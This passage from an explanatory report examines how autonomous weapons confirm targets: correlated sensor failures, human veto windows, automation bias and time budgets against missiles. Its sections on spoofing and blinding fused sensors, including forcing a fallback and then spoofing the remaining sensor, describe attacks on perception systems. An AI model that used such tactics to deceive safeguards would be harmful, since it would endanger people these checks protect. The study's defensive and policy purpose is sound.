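A beta of just 1 percent doubles the number of false alarms. Misses have a separate beta. Under the two-of-three rule, the ship misses 7 attackers in 1,000 if the sensors' misses are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause (a beta of 10 percent).

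Records of past failures are the best source for beta, but duplicates rarely fail together, so there is little data. The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides another way to estimate it. Engineers score a design by answering questions such as whether the units sit in separate cabinets and whether different people maintain them. They then use the standard to convert the score into a beta, typically between 1 and 10 percent for sensors.

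Those values describe equipment that breaks in a chemical plant or a reactor. Nobody has comparable records for sensors that work properly but give the wrong label, so applying a valve's 5 percent to them would be a guess. Beta also changes with conditions. Fog may cause hardly any of a camera's errors over a year but nearly all of them on one morning. An enemy who finds a trick that works on both sensors will also use it as often as possible, so a peacetime average is irrelevant.

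Experiments can't easily settle the matter either. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

### How a second safeguard can make people careless

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. They can introduce new shared failures, and they can encourage people to shirk because each guard assumes another is watching. They can also tempt an organisation to take more risk, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

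Adding a second sensor could make a ship slightly more likely to fire on harmless aircraft if the crew stops checking for false alarms. Suppose the ship has one sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and an alert crew catches nine out of ten false alarms. The ship then fires on 0.1 percent of harmless aircraft. If the navy adds a second sensor with a beta of 10 percent, the false-alarm rate before any human check falls to 0.108 percent. If the crew stays just as alert, the ship fires on only 0.011 percent of harmless aircraft. If the crew decides that two sensors can't both be wrong and stops checking, the ship fires on 0.108 percent, slightly more than with one sensor and an alert crew.

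Sagan did not claim that redundancy always fails, and nobody has measured how much less attentive a real crew becomes when its weapon gains a sensor. But the temptation to rely on the other components is real. Knight and Leveson noted that, before their experiment, advocates of having several programs vote on an answer had argued that each could be less reliable than a program working alone, and someone had even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Minab school strike described similar shirking by staff who expected the targeting software to flag outdated intelligence.

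### Deceiving sensors that must agree

An enemy can deliberately choose a cause that affects both sensors, whereas an accidental cause does so only by chance. Most public experiments on this concern self-driving cars, because researchers can get the data and the software. Even for cars, there is little evidence on combined sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only seven that attacked systems combining several sensors. Only 15 of the 48 included tests in the real world. Researchers who had fooled one sensor often recommended adding another without checking that this would work.

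Combining a camera with lidar often did not prevent mistakes in tests of deliberate attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes two such tests. In 2021, Cao and colleagues made physical objects that all the camera-lidar detectors they tested failed to notice. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues compromised all eight perception algorithms they tried, some using lidar alone and some using lidar with a camera. They manipulated only the lidar and kept the false data consistent with the camera's view, so a simple check for agreement between the sensors could have accepted it.

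*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an attack in which researchers inserted matching false objects into camera and lidar data. The system under test accepted them as real in 342 of 400 attempts, or 85.5 percent. The joint error rate of one in 10,000 assumes independent sensors, so it does not apply when an opponent causes both errors. The attack's success rate, in turn, assumes that someone can produce the false readings. Khan and colleagues, who ran a similar simulation, do not claim that such an attack would work physically in all conditions, and they list several obstacles, including weather and the filters on car cameras.

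Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on recorded driving data, altering one sensor's data at a time. Strongly blurring the camera images cut the accuracy of two object detectors by about a quarter, from 0.363 to 0.272 and from 0.473 to 0.354 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. The average error of one system that estimates distances grew fivefold. Radar attacks had far less effect, and deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered the two detectors' accuracy by less than 3 percent.

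The radar result is less reassuring than it may seem, because these systems withstand a bad radar mainly by making little use of radar. A weapon built the same way would have two sensors but, for most purposes, would rely on only one.

Visible-light and infrared cameras measure different radiation, but both feed software that searches for a familiar outline, so the same disguise can fool both. In 2023 Wei, Huang and colleagues hid people from both kinds of detector with a single physical patch.

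The car experiments are only an analogy for weapons, because military sensors work at other ranges and wavelengths and their designers expect interference. An enemy usually can't download the target recogniser and practise on it, as academic researchers can, but a state has more money than a university laboratory and may capture a weapon intact. The experiments show that agreement between sensors can fail under deliberate attack, but their percentages don't apply to any missile or gun.

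### Spoofing one sensor and blinding one

An enemy can *spoof* a sensor, making it report something false, or *blind* it, so that it reports nothing useful. The effect depends on the confirmation rule. In the table, the warship's sensors have their usual false-alarm rate of 1 percent and detection rate of 95 percent. The enemy controls only the radar, and either makes it report a threat every time or prevents it from ever reporting one.

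| Rule | Radar always reports a threat | Radar never reports a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1% false alarms, 95% detection | No false alarms, no detection |
| Either of two | 100% false alarms, 100% detection | 1% false alarms, 95% detection |
| Two of three | 1.99% false alarms, 99.75% detection | 0.01% false alarms, 90.25% detection |

If both sensors must agree, spoofing the radar can't cause a shot on its own, but it removes the benefit of confirmation because firing then depends only on the camera. Blinding the radar stops the weapon from firing at all. If either sensor is enough, blinding the radar has little effect, but spoofing it makes the ship fire at anything the radar falsely reports as a target.

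An enemy who wants a missile to reach the ship will try to blind a sensor, while an enemy who wants the ship to shoot down an airliner, perhaps to start a crisis, will try to spoof a sensor. If a navy protects airliners by requiring every sensor to agree before the ship fires, an attacker can stop the ship from firing by blinding just one. A navy that adopts this rule should therefore expect jamming.

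Requiring two of three sensors to agree is the best of these rules against an enemy who can reach only one sensor, because the rule still works whether the enemy spoofs that sensor or blinds it. It requires buying and protecting a third sensor. Spoofing two sensors makes the ship fire at everything, while blinding two prevents it from firing at all.

### What to do when a sensor drops out

A weapon must first detect that it has lost a sensor. A camera in thick fog and a camera pointed at an empty sky may both report no aircraft, but only the second report is evidence against a threat. If the computer counts the fogged camera's report as a "no", a rule that requires both sensors to confirm a target will prevent firing, and no one will be warned that half of the system is useless. If the computer counts it as an abstention, someone must have decided in advance what the weapon may do with only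 the remaining sensor.

If the sensors disagree, one choice is to hold fire. Engineers make similar choices in other systems where a safe state exists. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and if they disagree, the lights turn red. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much for a preset time, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures to land.

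For a munition searching for trucks behind enemy lines, holding fire is a safe default because abandoning the attack rarely endangers anyone on its own side. A ship under missile attack has no safe default, because holding fire protects airliners but leaves the crew exposed.

The weapon can instead *fall back to fewer sensors*. This keeps the defence running but weakens the confirmation rule. If the ship's radar fails and the camera may authorise a shot alone, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.01 to 1 percent. With 10 attackers among 10,000 aircraft, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 90 percent to 9. An enemy can exploit this by blinding one sensor to trigger the fallback and then spoofing the other, since the confirmation rule that would have stopped the spoof no longer applies.

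Falling back on the remaining sensors also requires software that can work with them alone. When Gao and colleagues removed the lidar signal, all seven systems stopped working. Without the camera, three stopped and two others did badly. They then added a direct path from the lidar to the final result in two of the systems that had failed. Both recovered almost all of their normal performance without a camera, but still didn't work without lidar. So engineers can build a fallback, but only for a loss they have planned for. Even then, Roheda and colleagues warn that a system that correctly detects a damaged sensor and ignores it may perform worse, because it loses information that only that sensor supplied.

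The last option is to *hand over to a person*. A person may know things that no sensor measures, for example that an airliner took off late. But the crew loses the same radar as the computer and has to judge from the same camera in the time that remains. A handover helps most when the person has another source of information, such as a radio call to the pilot or a second ship.

If holding fire puts nobody at risk, it should be the default when a sensor is lost. If it does put people at risk, as on the ship, the fallback rule needs as much care as the original one, because bad weather or jamming can trigger it just when a mistake is most likely. A cautious design would also take into account why the sensor dropped out. Sudden loss of the radar during a tense encounter suggests an attack, which makes both a real missile and a spoofed camera more likely. The right response then depends on which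 of the two the commander fears more.

### What makes sensors more independent

Using *different physics* helps if the second sensor is insensitive to whatever misleads the first. In fog, lidar adds little to a camera because both rely on light, while radar works through fog and darkness. Radar is less helpful against a decoy that both reflects radio waves and resembles an aircraft. Designers should therefore list the first sensor's likely mistakes and choose a second sensor that would catch them. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware engineers already search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, instead of relying on separate teams to differ by chance.

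Roheda and colleagues describe two extremes, similar sensors and dissimilar ones. Five radars looking at the same object give no new kind of information, but their readings can confirm each other, which guards against a stray echo or a broken receiver. Dissimilar sensors measure different features and together give a clearer picture of what the object is. A weapon that needs protection from both faulty readings and misidentification would need both duplicate and dissimilar sensors. With dissimilar sensors alone, confirmation is also harder to interpret, because "hot" and "tank-shaped" can both be true without either reading confirming the other.

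*Separate processing* means each sensor has its own computer, power supply and software, and produces its own decision before the decisions are combined. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking whether the sensors' results are consistent and estimating how reliable each sensor is at that moment. These checks would catch many faults in a single sensor, but not the coordinated attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, where the false readings matched.

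The sensors also can't be completely separated, however much engineers spend. To establish that the radar and the camera have detected the same aircraft, the computer must compare times and positions, so the two sensors need a common reference. N-version programmers had the same problem. In the UCLA flight-control study, the teams had to produce matching intermediate results so that a computer could compare them, and Knight and Leveson argue that this made the supposedly diverse programs nearly identical in design. Checking the shared clock and position against an outside source can reduce the risk of a shared error, though that source can also fail.

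*Separate data* means different recordings from different places, labelled by different people. This solves the problem of the mislabelled ambulance if the second group identifies the vehicle itself rather than copying the first group's list. Using a different supplier may not be enough. In the coding experiment, among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same cases, as did 55 percent of those from different systems.

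These measures are worth having even if the sensors remain far from independent. If better separation lowers beta from 10 percent to 1 percent, the ship's joint false-alarm rate drops from 0.108 to 0.020 percent, which is a larger reduction than adding any number of sensors with the old weakness could achieve. None of these measures would protect the concrete pump. To do that, someone has to narrow the profile or add a different kind of evidence, such as a list of construction sites or a person who recognises the machine.

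## What does a delay before firing buy?

A delay before firing gives the machine time to discard errors that change from one reading to the next, and gives a person time to add facts that the machine doesn't have. If neither happens, the delay postpones the shot by a few seconds but doesn't change it.

### Three scans out of five

Suppose the warship's radar scans the sky every four seconds, and each scan flags 80 percent of attackers and 1 percent of harmless aircraft as threats. Under a three-of-five rule, the ship may fire on an object only if at least three of five successive scans flag it.

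The arithmetic is the same as for several sensors. Three scans out of five can report a threat in ten different ways, so if scans err independently, the chance of exactly three false alarms is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or 0.00098 percent. The chance of three or more is about 0.001 percent. For an attacker, the chances of three, four and five reports are 20.5, 41.0 and 32.8 percent, which add up to about 94 percent.

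Both kinds of error fall because the rule requires repeated detections but allows two missed scans. However, the fifth scan comes 16 seconds after the first, and in that time a jet flying at 250 metres per second gets 4 kilometres closer.

Taking five readings within a tenth of a second would barely delay firing, but the readings would not be independent. If a wave crest reflects the radar for a second or two, all five readings pick up the same crest.

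### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of scans wastes time on easy cases. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential test*, which keeps gathering evidence until it crosses an upper or a lower bound. For the ship it works like this:

1. The computer starts with a ratio of 1.
2. A scan that reports a threat multiplies the ratio by 80, because such a report is 80 times as likely for an attacker as for a harmless aircraft (80 percent against 1 percent). A scan that reports no threat divides it by about 5 (99 percent against 20 percent).
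3. If the ratio reaches the upper bound, the computer declares a threat. If it reaches the lower bound, the computer dismisses the aircraft. Otherwise the radar scans again.

The bounds follow from the error rates the designer will tolerate. The upper bound is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and the lower bound is the share of attackers missed divided by the share of harmless aircraft correctly dismissed. If the designer accepts 0.001 percent false alarms and 6 percent misses, the bounds are about 94,000 and 0.06. Two empty scans at the start lower the ratio to 0.04, so the computer dismisses the aircraft. Three threat reports in a row at the start raise it to 512,000, so the computer declares a threat.

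The table compares this test with the three-of-five rule, assuming that scans are independent and that the computer stops counting once the remaining scans can't change the result.

| | Three of five | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| Detection rate | 94% | 96% |
| Average scans for a harmless aircraft | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Average scans for an attacker | 3.6 | 3.8 |
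| Attackers still undecided after five scans | 0% | 14% |

Wald's test makes fewer errors and clears harmless aircraft faster. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent readings, no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average. But the test doesn't limit the number of scans, and after five it still hasn't classified about one attacker in seven. The designer therefore has to add a deadline and choose whether to treat any aircraft still unclassified by then as a threat.

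### Errors that survive every look

The 0.001 percent figure holds only if false alarms come and go from scan to scan. Suppose instead that 1 harmless aircraft in 1,000 fits the target profile so well that every scan reports it as a threat. It might be an airliner descending fast outside its usual corridor. The other harmless aircraft cause random false alarms on 0.9 percent of scans, so the average false alarm rate per scan is still 1 percent.

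The three-of-five rule now flags 0.1 percent of harmless aircraft, a hundred times as many as before. With 10 attackers among 10,000 aircraft, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 99 percent to 48 percent. Requiring six scans out of ten instead still leaves the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent. A common-cause failure puts the same floor under the false-alarm rate when several sensors must agree.

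Wald's test also flags the airliner as a threat, with apparent near-certainty. After five threat reports, the likelihood ratio would be 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion. The calculation treats each scan as independent evidence, but all five measured the same misleading speed and descent.

Testers would not notice the difference by counting false alarms per scan, since both radars raise one on 1 percent of scans. They have to track individual aircraft and count how many trigger the alarm repeatedly. Some of these persistent errors end if the weapon waits long enough, because an aircraft shows a different side as it turns or a storm moves on, though the storm may take an hour.

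### A legal minimum of five seconds

A delay might give a person time to recognise the airliner. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI argues that a supervisor with less time can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified, as it is of covert action. The proposal also excludes defensive systems that have no time to wait. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives as examples Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy rockets and missiles just before they hit a vehicle, and guns that shoot down mortar shells. The minimum would mainly cover non-time-critical attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

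An exclusion for incoming missiles is only as reliable as the software that recognises them. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had misclassified the jet as a missile, so the shot might have been exempt from the delay. ARI cites the case to show how little time the operator had, and concedes that it does not prove a five-second delay would have prevented the shooting.

In the example, a five-second delay would let the jet cover 1.25 kilometres of its 45-kilometre approach to the ship. Other defenders have far less to spare. ARI accepts that the rule would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed, but thinks the exclusions and waivers keep that disadvantage small.

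ARI bases its figure of five seconds on two kinds of research. It writes that studies of drivers show people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after seven. In combat research, delays of about ten seconds made identification worse, which sets an upper limit. Five seconds falls between these limits, and ARI calls it a minimum that commanders may raise.

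### What the drivers were able to notice

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked each as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast. They needed much more time for some judgements than for others.

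| What participants had to judge | When longer clips stopped helping clearly |
|---|---|
| Which lanes the cars were in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | 12 seconds |
| Whether they were faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds |

ARI's limits of three and seven seconds fit the first two rows. But a crew deciding whether a jet is attacking needs to know its speed and course, and participants took longest to judge speed. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can follow them.

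They did not test five seconds, and they write that they cannot recommend a single time because the time needed depends on how complex the traffic is. They also warn that their results may underestimate the time people need. None of the cars changed lane or speed, and the participants, aged 20 to 31, came from an engineering university and knew that a test would follow each clip. Participants who felt they had enough time did not place the cars significantly better than the rest. An operator's feeling of having had enough time may therefore be a poor guide to whether a veto window is long enough.

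Other driving research that Lu and colleagues review partly supports five seconds. In a 2015 experiment by Mok and colleagues, few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But in the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard and, according to Lu and colleagues, needed at least eight to detect it as accurately as when they had been driving all along.

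It is doubtful that any of this carries over to weapons. An air-defence operator who has watched the screen for an hour may need less time than a driver looking up from a book, because the operator already has some awareness of the situation and the driver has almost none. But other differences may mean the operator needs more time. The driver can see the road, while the operator may see only a symbol that the computer has labelled "hostile", and the driver doesn't have to work out whether the car ahead is disguised. ARI calls driving a close civilian analogue and uses it because there is little research on weapon operators.

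The driving studies are good evidence that one or two seconds is too little time for someone who has to take in a new situation, but they don't show that five seconds is enough.

### A ten-second delay of another kind

ARI's upper limit comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence study in which volunteers played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends, who differed in weapon, uniform and posture. The volunteers could call up a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers' positions as blue dots.

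In the second experiment, 24 volunteers played four rounds. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds, but in the middle two it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Volunteers shot at friendly soldiers far more often when the map lagged, though they still hit more than 90 percent of the enemies. Telling them about the lag before the third round did not help. Their performance recovered when the map was accurate again, so tiredness doesn't explain the errors.

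Bryant and Smith delayed the information their volunteers received but let them shoot whenever they liked. Because no one had to wait before firing, the experiment can't support ARI's claim that a veto window becomes harmful at ten seconds.

In the experiment, a friend walking across the checkpoint had moved away from his dot on the map, so he probably looked like someone not marked as friendly. If a ship's display freezes while an operator considers a shot, it goes out of date in the same way, and a decision made after ten seconds of thought could be worse than an immediate one. The volunteers were defence staff and students using a simple simulator, so trained soldiers might cope better. But a warning made no difference, which suggests that people find it hard to correct for old information even when they know it is old.

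### Does time pressure make people trust the machine?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Researchers can measure it by asking people for their own answer, showing them a wrong answer from a computer, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer.

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether automation bias gets stronger as decision time gets shorter, although Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that research has established that it does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on how pathologists use computer advice, traces the idea to the theory that time pressure adds to people's mental load, so they rely more on the machine. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people depended more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they depended on it less. The effect may differ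 from task to task. Reading a computer's advice takes time too, so people in a hurry might ignore it when they can see the object for themselves, but an operator who has no other view of the target can't do that.

Military evidence is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the American public. Participants had to identify targets in a hypothetical military task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also looked for *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a computer's advice even when it is good. On a ship under attack, that mistake would let missiles through. The researchers think the cadets' training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but write that they can't prove it. Cadets answering a hypothetical question may also behave differently from a crew that believes a missile is coming.

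More time would not correct automation bias in an operator who sees no reason to doubt the computer. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition". Operators also need training, a display that shows why the machine recommends a shot, and commanders who expect them to question it.

Bode and Watts (2021) set out similar conditions in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems. They say an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice. In their view, automation has reduced operators to a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators have little to do until something goes wrong, and must then work out in seconds what the system has been doing. A law requiring a five-second delay would give them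 slightly more time but would not otherwise change the job.

### If nobody acts in time

A veto window matters most when the operator is busy, and the outcome then depends on what the system does by default when the window expires. Suppose a crew receives 20 alerts, 10 for attackers and 10 for harmless aircraft, and judges nine out of ten correctly when it has time to look. The table gives the average results under the two defaults.

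| Share of alerts the crew gets to | Fire unless stopped: harmless aircraft fired on | Fire unless stopped: attackers missed | Hold unless approved: harmless aircraft fired on | Hold unless approved: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| One in ten | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

If the crew reviews every alert before the delay ends, it makes no difference whether the system fires or holds fire by default. If the crew reviews only one alert in ten, the default determines what happens with the other nine. Describing both arrangements as human control would hide the fact that firing by default risks nine wrong engagements, while holding fire risks missing nine attackers.

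The default might influence the crew's judgement, which the table doesn't account for. Someone who stops a shot takes the blame if the aircraft turns out to be an attacker, while someone who does nothing can say that the system fired. "Hold unless approved" reverses this pressure, because the person has to act to kill.

ARI's proposal is not entirely clear about whether the weapon should hold fire or attack if no one responds. The longer paper says that the law would turn fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, in which the weapon stops and waits for approval, which implies holding fire. But the shorter article describes five seconds that must "elapse" between the machine's recommendation and the attack, and it cites as a precedent the Aegis system, which supervisors can override. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects would arguably satisfy that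 wording, so if Congress wants the weapon to hold fire until someone approves, the law has to say so.

### How alerts use up the window

A five-second delay before firing gives an operator five seconds to assess an alert only if nothing else needs attention. At 20 alerts a minute, the delays overlap, and one person has an average of three seconds for each alert.

The windows overlap at lower rates too, because alerts don't arrive evenly spaced. The last column of the table shows how often an alert would have the operator's full attention for its entire five-second window, if alerts arrive at random.

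| Alerts per minute | Average seconds available for each | Alerts whose window overlaps no other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 72% |
| 6 | 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 3 | 4% |

At six alerts a minute, almost two thirds of the alerts overlap with another one, even though the operator seems to have twice the time needed. The overlap would probably be worse in a real attack than with random timing, since an enemy who fires several missiles tends to fire them together. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to fill the operator's screen. A second operator helps if the crew has agreed who handles which alert.

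Confirmation can protect the veto window by reducing the number of alerts. Suppose a coastal station checks 2,000 birds, boats and aircraft a minute and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of them, or 20 a minute. If two sensors must agree, and a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers both, about two alerts a minute remain, which gives the operator nearly 30 seconds for each.

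Most of those remaining false alarms misled both sensors, so they will tend to look convincing to a person too. Long quiet stretches between alerts also make it harder to stay attentive. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that people who supervise a system that rarely acts get bored and their minds wander.

### Deciding before the battle

Devitt proposes a different answer to the shortage of time. She argues that training can speed up practised reactions but not careful moral and legal reasoning, so people should do that reasoning before they send the weapon out. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would set out what an autonomous system may do and take responsibility for it.

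To prepare a directive, commanders would work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers could slow down a simulated engagement that normally takes two seconds so that the commanders could examine each step and ask whether they would accept it. The chapter describes a method but does not specify which attacks a directive should allow.

A directive written in advance could suit the defensive systems that ARI excludes from its minimum, because nobody can judge a rocket that arrives within milliseconds. Commanders could also use one to set the timeout default and the bounds of a sequential test while they have time to debate them. But a directive covers only what its writers foresaw. They can decide how to treat an aircraft that doesn't answer the radio, but they can't know in advance that a particular airliner will be late and have a broken radio.

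### What has to arrive during the wait

A person with a veto works like one more sensor whose confirmation is required before the ship fires, so a veto based only on the computer's own radar track adds almost nothing. In a hypothetical case in ARI's article, a naval officer has time to read the computer's 94 percent confidence score but not to check whether the radio signals come from the vessel in the picture. Another five seconds would help her only if she could check this on her display or with a colleague.

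The length of a useful delay therefore depends on how quickly new information can arrive. In an invented example, the ship radios an unidentified aircraft when the chance that it is hostile is 50 percent, and holds fire if the pilot gives a credible answer.

| | After 5 seconds | After 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pilots who have answered | 10% | 70% |
| Attackers who have answered, to deceive the ship | 1% | 5% |
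| Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile | 52% | 76% |

Five seconds after the ship's call, silence is almost no evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because most harmless pilots haven't had time to reply. If the ship fires on silent aircraft at that point, it spares one harmless aircraft in ten. Waiting 30 seconds would spare seven in ten, but one attacker in twenty would also reply and be spared. Even then, about a quarter of the silent aircraft are harmless, so the ship would still need other evidence.

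Among other sources, a new IFF query takes a moment, the next radar sweep takes four seconds, and a fighter may need several minutes to get close enough for its pilot to look at the target. Each helps with different mistakes. For the airliner that fits the target profile, five more radar sweeps would only repeat the error, but a call to air traffic control could correct it if someone answers in time.

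## How much delay can self-defence afford?

A defender can wait only until the last moment when a shot can still stop the attacker. In the examples below, that moment is minutes away for a jet and about 17 seconds for a fast missile skimming the sea. For a rocket fired at a tank from across a street, that moment passes before anyone could react.

### A time budget for one missile

A missile flying just above the water stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. A textbook formula gives the distance, in kilometres, at which a radar can first see it:

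4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

Both heights are in metres, and the 4.12 allows for the air bending radar waves slightly downwards. If the warship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 kilometres.

The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away. Its interceptor averages 600 metres per second, so it needs 8.3 seconds to travel that far. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 75 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5-kilometre mark. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time leaves 67 seconds for all decisions. At 900 metres per second, the missile takes 25 seconds, which leaves 17 seconds.

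Every safeguard has to fit within those 17 seconds. If the radar scans every four seconds and three out of five scans must detect a threat, confirmation comes 8 to 16 seconds after the first scan. If a five-second veto window follows, the ship fires with 4 seconds to spare at best and 4 seconds too late at worst.

Waiting for a second sensor can also use up the available time. A computer compares two readings almost instantly, but both sensors must first detect the missile. If haze keeps the infrared camera from detecting it until it is 10 kilometres away, requiring both sensors to agree uses 59 of the 67 seconds available against the slower missile. Against the faster one, it uses 20 seconds, which is more than the ship has.

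All these budgets are optimistic because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. Waves can hide a small missile for longer.

### The second shot

A five-second delay can also leave the ship without time for a second shot. Suppose the crew fires one interceptor, takes three seconds to see whether it hit, and fires another if it missed. The second interceptor must still meet the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so the crew has to fire the first much earlier.

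| Missile speed | Decision time if one shot is enough | Decision time if the ship wants a second try | The same after a five-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 67 s | 50 s | 45 s |
| 600 m/s | 29 s | 7 s | 2 s |
| 900 m/s | 17 s | None | None |

The delay matters most against a missile travelling at 600 metres per second. It leaves less than two seconds for everything else, which in practice rules out a second shot. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting and misses are independent, losing the second shot cuts the chance of stopping the missile from 91 percent to 70 percent.

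The ship can instead fire two interceptors at once, which restores the 91 percent. This is the only way to reach that figure against the fastest missile. But the ship then uses two interceptors on every target, real or false, whereas firing one at a time would use an average of 1.3 on each real missile.

### From rockets to ballistic missiles

The table compares other threats. The distances and speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration, except those for the ballistic missile. The times run to impact, so the defender's own shot must reach its target within them.

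| Threat | Assumed distance and speed | Time to impact | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank rocket | 150 m at 300 m/s | 0.5 s | Sensors already watching; no person |
| Mortar round | 3 km at 200 m/s | 15 s | Several radar readings; a very short veto at most |
| Small attack drone | 2 km at 30 m/s | 67 s | A camera check and a person |
| Sea-skimming missile | 27.6 km at 300 or 900 m/s | 92 or 31 s | Fast confirmation; a short veto |
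| Jet aircraft | 60 km at 250 m/s | 240 s | Confirmation, radio calls and a person |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | From launch | Under 30 min | Two kinds of sensor and consultation |

A second sensor can confirm a target much faster than a person can, so it remains usable when an attack leaves no time for human confirmation. Even in half a second, a tank's defences could require a radar and an infrared detector to agree before firing, provided both already cover that direction. However, this requirement would make the defences miss more rockets.

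### How certain is certain enough?

The time budget shows how long a commander can wait. Whether to fire at the end of the wait depends on the probability P that the object is a threat, and on how much harm would result from firing on a harmless object or holding fire against a real threat.

Call the cost of a wrong engagement C_w and the cost of a missed threat C_m. Firing does harm only if the object is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_w. Holding does harm only if the object is a threat, so its expected cost is P × C_m. Firing is the less costly choice when

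P > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

Suppose the unknown aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people on board, and an attack would kill 100 of the ship's crew. The threshold is 200/300, so the crew should fire only if the aircraft is more than 67 percent likely to be an attacker. If an attack would kill 1,000 people on an aircraft carrier, the threshold drops to 17 percent.

The formula assumes that firing always stops an attacker. If firing works only 70 percent of the time, its benefit shrinks and the first threshold rises to 74 percent. Anyone using the formula must also decide which harms to count, and a navy that counts only deaths gets a different threshold from one that also counts the risk of starting a war. The law of war limits attacks on civilians whatever threshold the formula gives.

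Waiting is a third choice. The next table uses the same penalties, 200 and 100, and the radio call from the earlier example. Within 30 seconds, 70 percent of harmless pilots and 5 percent of attackers answer the call. A single shot stops 70 percent of attackers. Firing at once leaves time for a second shot, which raises the share stopped to 91 percent, but firing after the call leaves time for only one.

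| Chance the aircraft is hostile | Expected deaths: fire now | Never fire | Call, then fire if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 143 | 30 | 52 |
| 70% | 66 | 70 | 41 |
| 95% | 19 | 95 | 35 |

Waiting for an answer to the call is the best choice when the probability that the aircraft is an attacker is between about 47 and 85 percent. Below that range, the crew should hold fire even if nobody answers, so the call can't change the decision, though making it does no harm. Above it, waiting saves too few airliners to make up for the attackers that get through because the crew has lost the chance to fire a second time.

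A single mandatory delay can't match this pattern, because the best wait depends on how uncertain the crew is.

### HMS Sheffield: a warning that other ships had

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets flew towards the British fleet too low for most of its radars to detect. The crew of the destroyer Glasgow detected them and broadcast the code word for an attack with Exocet anti-ship missiles. Glasgow also fired *chaff*, clouds of metal strips that draw a radar-guided missile away from a ship. Sheffield, a nearby destroyer, fired no chaff and was hit by an Exocet, which killed 20 people.

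The jets launched their missiles from 32 to 48 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missiles would take roughly two minutes to reach the ship. Sheffield's crew lost most of that time because they did not realise that an attack had begun until lookouts saw the missile's smoke. Sheffield's own receiver for enemy radar signals gave no warning because transmissions from the ship's satellite terminal were blocking it.

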